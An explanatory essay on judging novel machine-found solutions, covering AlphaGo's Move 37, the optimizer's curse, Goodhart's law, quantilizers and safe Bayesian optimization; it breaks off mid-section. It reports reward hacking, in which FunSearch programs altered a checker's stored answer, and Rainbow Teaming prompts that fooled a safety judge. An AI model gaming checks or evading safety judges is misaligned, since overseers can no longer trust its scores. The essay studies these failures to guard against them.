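# Weighing the value of novel AI-found solutions against their hazard

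## What makes a machine-found solution unfamiliar, and how it can do harm

An optimizer is a program that searches for a good solution to a stated problem by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that score well. Engineers and scientists now use optimizers, most of which rely on machine learning, to lay out computer chips, propose materials, steer the plasma in fusion experiments and run cooling plants. Some of the solutions look nothing like what a person would have designed. Some of these are better than anything known before, but others only look better because the test that scored them fails on cases its builders did not anticipate. Someone has to decide whether to use each solution, often before anyone can explain why it works.

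### The optimization loop

Even elaborate programs for finding solutions usually follow the same basic procedure. One component proposes candidates. An evaluator, which may be a simulator, a learned model, a suite of tests or a person, scores each candidate. The program keeps the better candidates, builds the next batch from them, and repeats, sometimes millions of times.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, is a simple example of the loop. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising machine behavior, describes its use on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model wrote short programs that gave each point a priority. Ordinary code turned the priorities into a set of points, and an automatic checker tested whether the set was valid. The system then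 gave the better programs back to the language model to build on. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, recalled that the language models they used had no advanced knowledge of the problem, and attributed the creativity to "hill climbing in the code space". The search produced the largest improvement in twenty years to the known lower bound. The researchers helped by spotting a symmetry in some high-scoring code and restricting the search to sets that shared it.

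AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016, uses the same idea with more components. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes them. An imitation network learned to predict strong human players' moves from about 30 million examples played on an online server. A value network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, using 30 million games that the program played against itself. At each turn, the imitation network suggests moves, a search follows them a limited distance ahead, and the value network scores the positions it reaches. A faster, cruder player also plays some of those positions out to the end of the game to give a second estimate.

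During play, the imitation network biases the search toward human moves, but it only steers which moves the search examines. A move that people almost never play can still come out on top if its estimated value is high enough to overcome its low starting probability. Bailey argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that this must have happened with the program's most famous move. The successor program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games at all. In an account reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says that over 40 days of training the program arrived at the joseki, the corner patterns that Go players have refined over many centuries, and later dropped some of them in favor of patterns of its own. The program was scored on wins, regardless of how closely its play resembled that of humans. Unless a designer adds a term that rewards staying close to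 what people do, nothing in the score keeps an optimizer close to human practice.

### New compared with what?

AlphaGo's famous Move 37, in the second game against Lee, was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players learn early that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. Silver recalled that some onlookers thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer and went on to lose the game. In its account of the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand.

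Dean explains that this figure came from the imitation network. It therefore measures how far the move was from the play of strong people on one server, as one network had learned it. Move 37 looks quite ordinary by another measure, since a recent network in KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program, gives it a probability of roughly one in four before any search.

A solution is novel if it falls outside a stated reference, which may be the habits of experts, a database, or a model's training data. A claim of novelty is incomplete unless the reference is named.

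Whether a solution is new can have more than one answer, as a case from quantum optics shows. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from laboratory components and computed the resulting state of the light. Krenn allowed it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (roughly, a pair that shares one of three possible colors), and assumed that the combination could reach 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions at most. A week later the program had found a state with ten. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that it took days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's doctoral adviser, to understand why. The design left open which crystal the photons had come from, and this uncertainty supplied the extra dimension. Leonard Mandel's group had invented the technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn had never come across it. Nobody had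 connected it with this sort of entanglement before, and Krenn's group went on to generalize it by hand. Chemists have since had a similar dispute over whether the compounds made by a robotic laboratory called A-Lab were new.

### Why Go could settle the matter

Opinion of Move 37 changed quickly. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who heads Google DeepMind, calls the move decisive and recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Analysis with stronger programs rates the move as very good, though not the only good one, and does not show that it decided the game.

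People could find out that Move 37 was good because Go has an exact definition of winning. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training methods, says the move was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. AlphaGo's value network, by contrast, only estimated who would win, and it could be wrong. In the fourth game Lee played Move 78, to which Google also gave odds of one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo lost. According to IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the team's plans for the following day so that they could look for a bug. They found none. Lee had played a brilliant move, and the program had handled it badly. AlphaGo's loss under the rules of Go exposed the failure within hours.

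Most engineering goals are hard to specify completely. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of tasks whose goals are progressively harder to specify. Chess defines winning clearly. In the video game StarCraft, people silently assume further conditions, such as a limit on how many actions a player may take per minute. For a program that holds conversations or operates a computer, it is hard to write down any reward that matches what its designers want. Physical plant is surely closer to the hard end of this range than the easy end. An operator who asks for lower power consumption also wants the pumps to last and the night shift to be able to take over, and may not think to say so.

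If the score might be incomplete, a baffling strategy with a high score may be a good one that people never discovered. It may also be a bad one whose score is wrong because it led out-of-distribution, into situations unlike those for which anyone had checked the scoring. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people cannot in general be relied on to tell these apart, or even to notice that the question has come up. They compare the strategies human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Ruling out everything outside that area would remove harmful strategies that nobody could have recognized as such, but it would also remove excellent ones.

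### What the players gained

Go offers a rare chance to measure this, because professionals keep records of their games and went on studying the machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the program compared the chance of winning after its own best move with the chance after the human's move, and a smaller gap meant a better grade. To measure a game's novelty, the researchers found where in its first 60 moves the sequence stopped matching any earlier game in the database. The sooner this happened, the more novel the game.

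Grades stayed nearly flat for 66 years. They climbed after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and strong programs became available to everyone, and over the same period players began to leave known sequences sooner. In a regression comparing novel moves with the rest, a novel move before the superhuman programs was on average about 0.61 percentage points of winning chance worse than other moves. Afterwards it was about 0.09 points worse. Novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which left the novel ones almost level. These figures support a narrower claim than the one in Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, which reported that novel moves had come to add more to decision quality than known ones.

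Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had just memorized the computer's moves. About 40 percent of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the rest still improved. Replies to an opponent who had just strayed from the computer's line also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, a stage by which almost every game differs from all earlier recorded games. The researchers also added 600,000 computer-played moves to the database used to judge novelty, dated to just before the superhuman programs arrived, so that a copied sequence would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

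This evidence doesn't prove that the machines' novelty caused the better play, and the paper leaves that question open. The size of the benefit is also disputed. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), TuesdayBornWhale, writing as a competitive Go player, reads the same data as evidence of minimal impact on human performance. A gain of about one percentage point in winning chance per move is small, though a game contains many moves. The measurement is also somewhat circular, because KataGo is grading people who train with KataGo and similar programs. Early results were unimpressive. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) described professionals copying AlphaGo's openings without fully understanding them and without clearly consistent wins.

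But the change in how people play has lasted. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that by July 2026 professionals were spending hours a day with AI programs and had stopped using the old joseki. The programs also still surprise professionals. That month Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a series against KataGo despite a two-stone head start. He said afterwards that the third move had completely surprised him and undone everything he had prepared.

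### Three hazards

A bad idea in Go can only lose a game, but elsewhere an unfamiliar solution can do harm in three ways. Evidence that rules out one of them may not help rule out the others.

A solution has a *false score* when it does not do what its score indicates. The evaluator may be wrong on inputs unlike those its builders checked, and because the loop keeps whatever scores highest, it tends to keep errors that raise a candidate's score. Sometimes the candidate interferes with the test. In FunSearch, some programs altered the stored answer that the checker compared with their output. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. The natural defense is a second test that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

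*Unscored harm* occurs when a solution performs as promised but damages something that the score leaves out. Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to hold plasma steady in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic fusion device. The controller succeeded on the real machine, partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the equipment. Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists agreed this was a new control strategy and asked the team not to use it again. Recognizing the problem required knowledge of the coils; another test of plasma stability would not have helped, since the plasma was stable.

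No human engineer would have used those coils, and for good reason. But experts sometimes avoid a choice without good reason. Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017, sometimes bet around 10,000 dollars into a pot of 100 or 200. Strong players had long avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, and many have since taken them up. The two cases look alike from outside, because in both a machine does what experts never do. Experts' habits rest on a mix of good and outdated reasons, mostly unwritten, and an optimizer that starts without those habits has neither kind. Dharna and colleagues do see a tendency for programs that maximize average reward to give up the safety margin that people keep in reserve. One that played the board game Diplomacy as Germany built fleets and left its western border weak, which worked very well as long as France did not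 attack.

*Harmful knowledge* is a different problem, because the solution works and the danger lies in other people having it. Dharna and colleagues mention Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that get a language model past its own safeguards. In the case they recount, it instead found prompts that fooled the automatic safety judge, which is a false score. A prompt that worked would be harmful knowledge, since the model's developers could use it to strengthen the safeguards and anyone else could use it to get around them. More testing would not make such a prompt safer, because a confirmed attack is more dangerous than one that might not work. The decision therefore depends on who learns of it and how soon the developers can repair the weakness.

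## Decision theory: why the best-scoring unfamiliar candidate deserves a discount

An evaluator can give a wrong score even when it has no bug and no candidate has cheated. Even if its errors average out to zero, it will on average overrate the top-scoring candidate, because that candidate won partly by luck. Decision theorists have calculated the size of this effect, and similar calculations show when a test makes an unfamiliar design worth using.

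### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the value of three options, all worth exactly zero, and picks the one with the highest estimate. The errors in the estimates average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, and with ten options this rises to 1.54.

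Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that also covers options of unequal value. The proof compares the winner with the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high, because it won, and its true value is no higher, because the other option is the best. So the winner's error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

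The curse weakens when the options differ a lot in true value, since luck then rarely changes the winner. A faulty simulation behind some of the 2006 paper's figures made it seem to weaken faster than it does. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises the expected disappointment for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If a study of several ways to develop an oil field overestimates the oil in the ground, every plan looks too good and the mistake favors none of them.

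The best-scoring candidate can perform well below its score and still be a good choice. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) compares eight configurations on 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark for language models. The winner's score overstated its real accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, but its real accuracy was only 0.44 points below that of the best configuration.

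Picking the highest-scoring candidate leads to worse choices when some candidates' scores have larger errors than others. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an extreme case: ten bidders value an item that is worth the same to all of them, and one bidder knows its worth exactly. That bidder wins only if all nine others guess low, about once in five hundred auctions. A well-understood design competing against poorly understood ones is in much the same position.

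### Five hundred familiar designs and five hundred unfamiliar ones

Suppose a search produces 500 familiar designs, which resemble the cases the evaluator's builders checked, and 500 unfamiliar ones. In both groups, the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar designs and 2 on the unfamiliar ones. True values and errors are independent and normally distributed.

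A score is a true value plus an error, so scores vary more than true values. The standard deviation of the scores is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12, for familiar designs and √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, for unfamiliar ones. The highest of 500 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean. The highest score is therefore about 3.4 among familiar designs and about 6.8 among unfamiliar ones.

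Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each score toward what the analyst expected before seeing it:

expected true value = m + α × (score − m), where α = σ² / (σ² + s²)

Here m is the average true value in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the true values, and s is the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are small, α is close to 1 and the score barely changes, but if they are large, α is close to 0 because the score carries little information about the true value.

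| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of errors | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best score among 500 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Shrinkage factor α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average true value of the best scorer | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The top-scoring unfamiliar design scores twice as high as the top-scoring familiar one but is worth half as much. The unfamiliar designs are no worse as a group, and the truly best design in each group is worth about 3.0, but the evaluator is too noisy to identify the best unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar design would have to score about 13.6 to match the value of the top-scoring familiar design, which almost never happens among 500.

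In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing among 15 well-studied and 15 speculative charities, with the same ratios of error and equal average quality in both groups. Picking the charity with the highest estimate led to a speculative one 93 percent of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Always picking the top well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall. With shrinkage, the choice was a well-studied charity about 90 percent of the time and was right about three-quarters of the time.

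The top unfamiliar design may well still be worth measuring again, since in the thousand-design example it has roughly a one in ten chance of being truly better than the top familiar one. Rerunning the same simulator would mostly repeat the same error, though, and *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that fresh data may not help either. Even when analysts use separate data and models to choose and evaluate a policy, the estimate stays biased if the evaluating model is biased.

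Repeating the loop makes matters worse, because a program that keeps every apparent improvement also keeps some harmful changes. A change that makes things worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error will look like an improvement about one time in six. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that the measurements of such accepted changes are too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. The program therefore records a loss of one standard deviation as an average gain of about 0.5 standard deviations, and makes later changes to the worsened version.

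### When a higher score is worse news

If the errors in a score follow a bell curve, a higher score always means a higher expected value, even if each extra point adds only 0.2 to that value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, contrasts this ordinary regression toward the average with an "extremal" case, in which a strong search goes outside the range where score and value were correlated. A weaker search might never have revealed the problem.

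Both cases fall under Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak when errors follow a bell curve. But if huge errors are common enough compared with huge true values, the highest scores correspond to lower true values, and pushing the score up becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true values. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme errors and extreme true values are both rare, and they construct a case with frequent extreme errors in which over-optimization occurs.

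Some made-up numbers show how the reversal works. Suppose again that the designs are familiar, but that on one in a hundred a fault in the evaluator raises the standard deviation of its error from 0.5 to 10. A score of 3 still implies a true value of about 2.3, but a score of 8 almost certainly comes from the fault and implies a true value of about 0.1. An extremely high score is therefore a reason to check the evaluator before trusting the design. Quantilizers partly guard against such errors by choosing at random among good candidates instead of taking the top scorer.

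### What a test has to catch

Shrinkage helps rank designs, but an operator must also decide whether to use one at all. Suppose a design works with probability 0.95, gains 10 if it works and loses 1,000 if it fails. Using it untested is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5 on average.

The operator could first run a test that costs 1, catches 95 percent of failures and never rejects a working design, then use the design only if it passes. Working designs would still contribute 9.5. The probability that a design is bad and still passes is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the expected loss is 2.5. After subtracting the cost of the test, the expected gain is 6.

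But the people who built the test probably had familiar failures in mind. If it catches only 80 percent of the ways an unfamiliar design can fail, a bad design passes with probability 0.01, the expected loss is 10, and the total falls to −1.5. With these payoffs, the total is negative unless the test catches at least 83 percent of failures.

A pass means less when the test is weaker. About 1 in 380 designs that pass the 95 percent test will still fail, compared with about 1 in 96 that pass the 80 percent test. The break-even point is 1 in 101, so an operator who has already paid for the weaker test should reject the design even if it passes.

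If a second 80 percent test, also costing 1, missed failures independently of the first, only 4 percent of bad designs would pass both, and the total would rise to about +5.5. If both tests miss the same failures, the second only adds its cost. Unfamiliar designs may also be more likely to fail. If only 80 percent of them work, the operator ends up 3 behind even with the 95 percent test.

### Waiting, trying and committing

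A plant can drop a new control program overnight, but a chipmaker cannot take back a flaw in a million chips it has already sold. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices of this kind for the development of wild land. If nobody can undo the development, and better information about its effects will arrive later, then waiting has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call it option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that amounts to this:

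option value = E[max(U, K)] − max(E[U], E[K])

U is the payoff from using the new thing, K is the payoff from keeping the old, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. Someone who learns the truth and then chooses gets E[max(U, K)] on average, while someone who has to choose first gets max(E[U], E[K]). The difference between the two is never negative, because a person who learns something can always ignore it. This result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

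In the testing example, learning whether the design works before choosing is worth 9.5, because the operator would use it in the 95 percent of cases where it works and decline it otherwise. Choosing without knowing is worth 0, because the operator would decline. The option value is the difference, 9.5, which is the most that information about this design can be worth. The 95 percent test provides 7 of this value, before subtracting the cost of testing. The 80 percent test provides none, because the operator should decline whatever the result.

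Waiting can be right even for a design that already looks worth using. If failure meant a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, using the design untested would be worth 4.5, but running the 95 percent test first would be worth 8.25. Waiting can also be wrong, because its overall benefit can be negative even though the option value never is. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct a critic who had confused the two. And as OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out, delay achieves nothing if there is no way to learn more.

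Some uncertainty can be resolved only by going ahead with a project. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough to sell. This kind of uncertainty strengthens the case for starting on a small scale. They think environmental harm is usually different, because biologists can study the plants on a piece of land without anyone developing it. Engineers with an unfamiliar design face both situations. They can study much of its behavior in simulation, but anything the simulator leaves out will show up only on the real machine.

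A contained trial can reveal a design's faults while little is at stake. Running the design on one of a hundred identical machines puts 10 at stake instead of 1,000, and the average loss from failure drops from 50 to 0.5. These figures hold only if a failure on one machine doesn't spread to the others, and the trial is informative only if the failure appears before it ends. A month-long trial may miss a fault that takes three years to wear out a bearing.

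Containment can sometimes make up for not knowing whether a design is safe. If operators could cap the loss from failure at anything below 190, the design would be worth using without a test, because the expected loss would be below 0.05 × 190 = 9.5. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply related reasoning to whole economies. In their model, when society can learn about a new technology's risks over time, gradual adoption is best, typically at an increasing pace.

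### What caution gives up

An operator who declines every design like the one in the testing example turns away 19 that work for each one that fails. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues described this trade-off more generally when they introduced MONA, a training method that favors plans whose value an overseer can foresee. They claimed that there is a Pareto frontier between an AI system's capacity for "novel excellence" and the strength of the evidence that its actions have good consequences, so that along the frontier, more of one means less of the other. They conceded that a system trained with MONA might never find a Move 37, and they did not recommend the method for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

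Farquhar and colleagues assert the frontier without proving it, but Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) measured something close to it in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*. They simulated a film recommender with 800 films that the existing system could show and 200 new ones. Standard training methods sometimes produced recommenders that did much worse than the existing system. A safer method required strong statistical evidence that the new recommender would reach at least 95 percent of the old one's performance. It almost always met that requirement but showed hardly any new films, because the evidence came from records of past choices, which had no data on films that had never been shown. The researchers then relaxed the requirement step by step over several deployments, using the safety margin built up in earlier ones, which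 let the recommender explore new films without breaking the limit.

Better evidence can improve the tradeoff between value and hazard. With the 95 percent test, an operator can accept good designs that they would have had to refuse with the 80 percent test.

The same formulas also support a serious case against heavy discounts. The thousand-design example assumes that unfamiliar designs vary in true value no more than familiar ones do. This may be wrong, because engineers have already searched the familiar designs thoroughly, and the very good designs may be among the unfamiliar ones, along with the very bad. As titotal stresses, the discount depends on how large the spread in true values is relative to the spread in estimation errors. If the true values of the unfamiliar designs had a standard deviation of 2, the shrinkage factor would be 0.5. The best of them would score about 8.6 and be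 worth about 4.3, well ahead of the best familiar design at 2.7. The best designs in the two groups would be worth the same if that standard deviation were about 1.5.

The testing example also assumes that refusal loses nothing. If carrying on as before instead loses 60 on average, as it might for patients whose disease has no good treatment, the untested design, at −40.5, is the better bet. The harm from refusing new designs is harder to see, since people whom an unused design would have helped usually never find out. Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue.

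These objections can greatly reduce the discount, and may sometimes justify using a design without testing it, but they don't justify accepting the 6.8 with no discount at all.

### The numbers theory cannot supply

The formulas need the size of the errors, the spread of true values and the catch rate of the test. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy for this reason, asking where the probabilities are supposed to come from. One alternative in the lecture notes is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the candidate that can tolerate the largest errors and still meet it. For a single design, this tolerance is (score − minimum) / s, where s is the typical size of the design's errors. With a minimum of 1, the best familiar design tolerates errors 4.8 times their typical size, and the best unfamiliar one 2.9 times. With a minimum of 3, the unfamiliar design tolerates more, at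 1.9 times compared with 0.8 for the familiar one.

This method requires knowing the relative size of the errors, but not the spread of true values. It also starts from the raw scores without correcting them for luck. Under the assumptions of the thousand-design example, the familiar design has about a 26 percent chance of having a true value of 3 or more, and the unfamiliar one has about a 3 percent chance, so the reversal would be a mistake.

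People can estimate the spreads from data when they can measure many candidates with known precision. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that improves prompts, treats its own headline gain of 29.4 percent as biased upward. It estimates the spread of true effects from the candidates themselves and shrinks each gain with the formula above. This method requires a standard error for each measurement, and nobody can calculate one for a physical effect that a simulator leaves out. Practitioners often rely on judgment instead. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, partly because the inputs are so hard to estimate. But it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment.

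Catch rates are at least as hard to estimate. Engineers estimate them from known failures. Out of 20 known failures, a test with a 95 percent catch rate would find 19 on average, and a test with an 80 percent rate would find 16. In the example, that difference of three changes a gain of 6 into a loss of 1.5. An unfamiliar design may also fail in a way that is not on the list. Engineers can instead count how many designs that pass the test later fail in use, but this takes a long time. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 101 designs that pass will fail, they would need about 300 that passed and then all worked, and they have none for the first design of its kind.

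## Methods with guarantees: limiting how far a search may stray

Shrinking a score or judging a test requires numbers that engineers often lack, such as the size of the evaluator's errors on unfamiliar designs. Some methods don't need these numbers because they restrict what a program may choose, so a wrong score can do only limited damage. Quantilizers limit how often a program takes an unusual action. Safe Bayesian optimization limits how far each trial moves from settings already known to be safe, and runtime guards limit which commands reach the machine. All three methods have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions that someone has to check. The methods also rule out some good solutions along with the bad.

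### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed quantilizers in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action and might describe how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score and keeps the best-scoring ones until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If the base distribution describes a person, a quantilizer with q = 1 imitates that person, and as q shrinks toward 0, it approaches always picking the top-scoring action among those the person might take.

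Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the guarantee:

probability of choosing an action ≤ base probability / q

Keeping a fraction q of the distribution and scaling it back up to 100 percent multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q. Average harm therefore grows by at most a factor of 1/q, provided that no action has negative harm. With q = 0.01, average harm is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If an operator's ordinary choices would cause a serious accident once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. The limit holds however wrong the score is, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful.

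The same arithmetic limits novel actions. With q = 0.01, an action with a base probability of 1 in 10,000 has a probability of at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01 under the quantilizer, even if the evaluator ranks it first. AlphaGo's imitation network assigned Move 37 about that base probability, so a quantilizer built on that network would have played it at most about 1 time in 100. Setting q to 1 in 10,000 would let the program always play its top-ranked move, but the limit on harm would rise to 10,000 times the base's. The choice of base matters just as much. The recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a probability of about one in four, so a quantilizer with that base and q = 0.01 would play it every time if it ranked first. At any q, a quantilizer can't take an action that its base never takes.

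The program draws at random because a fixed choice would put all the probability on one action, and the hidden harm may lie in exactly that action. A contributor to the online discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why the program shouldn't take the action at the 99th percentile instead, but that choice has this weakness. According to *When to use quantilization*, so do programs that maximize the score minus a penalty for unusualness, since they too tend to settle on one action. A fixed choice can be better if someone knows how the errors are distributed, but one commenter in the discussion warns that the best percentile is sometimes very sensitive to small mistakes in that knowledge.

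The guarantee also requires that the effects left out of the score be harmful or neutral, though Carey extends it to hidden benefits of limited size. Suppose an operator regularly slows a plant down to protect the pumps, a benefit the score doesn't count. Because slowing down scores badly, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent of actions will drop it while keeping any harmful habits that score well. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be arbitrarily large, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If hidden harm has a known maximum but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or full optimization offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

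Carey also tried the method on three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to stay up and travel. Full optimization exploited the flaw in all three games, and quantilizers did better in each. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the guarantee applied. The programs had to learn the base from recorded play, which adds errors the theorem doesn't cover.

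### Choosing the base and the fraction

People cannot write down the probability of everything a careful operator might do, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests getting the base distribution by training a model on records of human behavior. The model's predictions may be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, and it may give some probability to actions people would never take. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyzes this problem for a related method, which penalizes a program for departing from an imitation of a trusted person. It proposes a pessimistic imitation that follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do". This restores the guarantee, but the pessimistic model may rule out every available action, in which case the program has to ask a human for help.

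The simplest approximation to a quantilizer, which users of language models call best-of-N, draws N actions from the base and takes the one with the highest score. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so its chance of being chosen is at most N times its base probability. Taking 100 draws therefore gives the same limit on harm as q = 0.01, but requires 100 times the computation of a single draw. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers this not worth the extra computation, since a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than its base to the extent that it becomes more capable.

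Some researchers have measured how strongly a search should favor high-scoring candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that as selection gets stronger, true quality commonly rises and then falls beyond a threshold. If there is a single peak, a simple search can find it, but this requires measuring true quality during the search. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot controllers that respond to images and instructions. Without selection, the controller completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3 percent. In one test condition, taking the highest-scoring of 75 candidates changed these figures to 48.7 and 7.8 percent. Favoring high scorers without always taking the top one improved them further, to 53.0 and 5.2 percent, but a very weak preference lost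 most of the gain. The best strength of preference differed between conditions, so an engineer who doesn't know what kind of error the evaluator makes can't just copy the setting from another project.

Another approach directly lowers the scores of unusual candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty meant to be small for a language model's typical answers and large for atypical ones. To be chosen, a good but unusual answer then needs a higher score before the penalty than an ordinary one.

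The guarantee weakens when decisions build on one another. If an accident requires two particular actions in a row, a program that applies q = 0.01 at each step could make the pair up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to whole sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. A more basic objection, from the same discussion about percentiles, is that finding a cure for cancer requires the program to do something unlikely, so it cannot also be restricted to likely actions. Quantilizers seem best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than a competent person is enough.

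### Expanding from settings known to be safe

A quantilizer's designers set its limits, and good results don't change them. When engineers can test one setting at a time, they can use the results to widen the range of settings they trust. Bayesian optimization is a common way to choose these tests. It fits a statistical model to past results, then picks the next setting based on the model's predictions and the uncertainty in those predictions. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) added a safety rule to this method and called the resulting algorithm SafeOpt.

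The user supplies at least one setting known to be safe, a performance threshold h that no trial may fall below, and a limit L on how fast performance can change from one setting to another. After each trial, SafeOpt computes a lower confidence bound on performance at the settings it already trusts. It then adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some trusted setting x satisfies

lower bound at x − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

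SafeOpt always picks the next trial from the safe set. The candidates are settings that might be the best so far and settings that might help the safe set grow, and SafeOpt tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. If the assumptions hold, then with a probability the user chooses, say 99 percent, no trial falls below the threshold and the search gets close to the best setting it can safely reach.

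Sui and colleagues tested the algorithm on movie recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation for injured patients, where a bad setting could be painful. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to the controllers of small four-rotor aircraft, starting from settings with which the aircraft already flew safely.

The best setting SafeOpt can safely reach may be far from the best one overall. Suppose a machine has a single dial, and its performance must stay at 10 or above and changes by at most 2 per unit of the dial. If the lower bound on performance at setting 5 is 14, SafeOpt can treat everything within (14 − 10) / 2 = 2 units as safe, which takes it up to 7. Suppose also that performance dips below 10 between settings 8 and 9, then climbs to 30 at setting 19. SafeOpt will never reach setting 19. To treat setting 9 or anything beyond it as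 safe, it would need a setting before the dip with performance so high that the closer settings in the dip would also have to be safe, and they aren't. As the search approaches 8, the safety margin shrinks to zero, so the steps do too.

With several dials, there may be a safe way around the dip, but SafeOpt can find it only by taking short steps through safe settings. It can therefore reach a good design if acceptable intermediates connect it to familiar ones, but it will miss a design that works only when several things change at once if every partial change fails.

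### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

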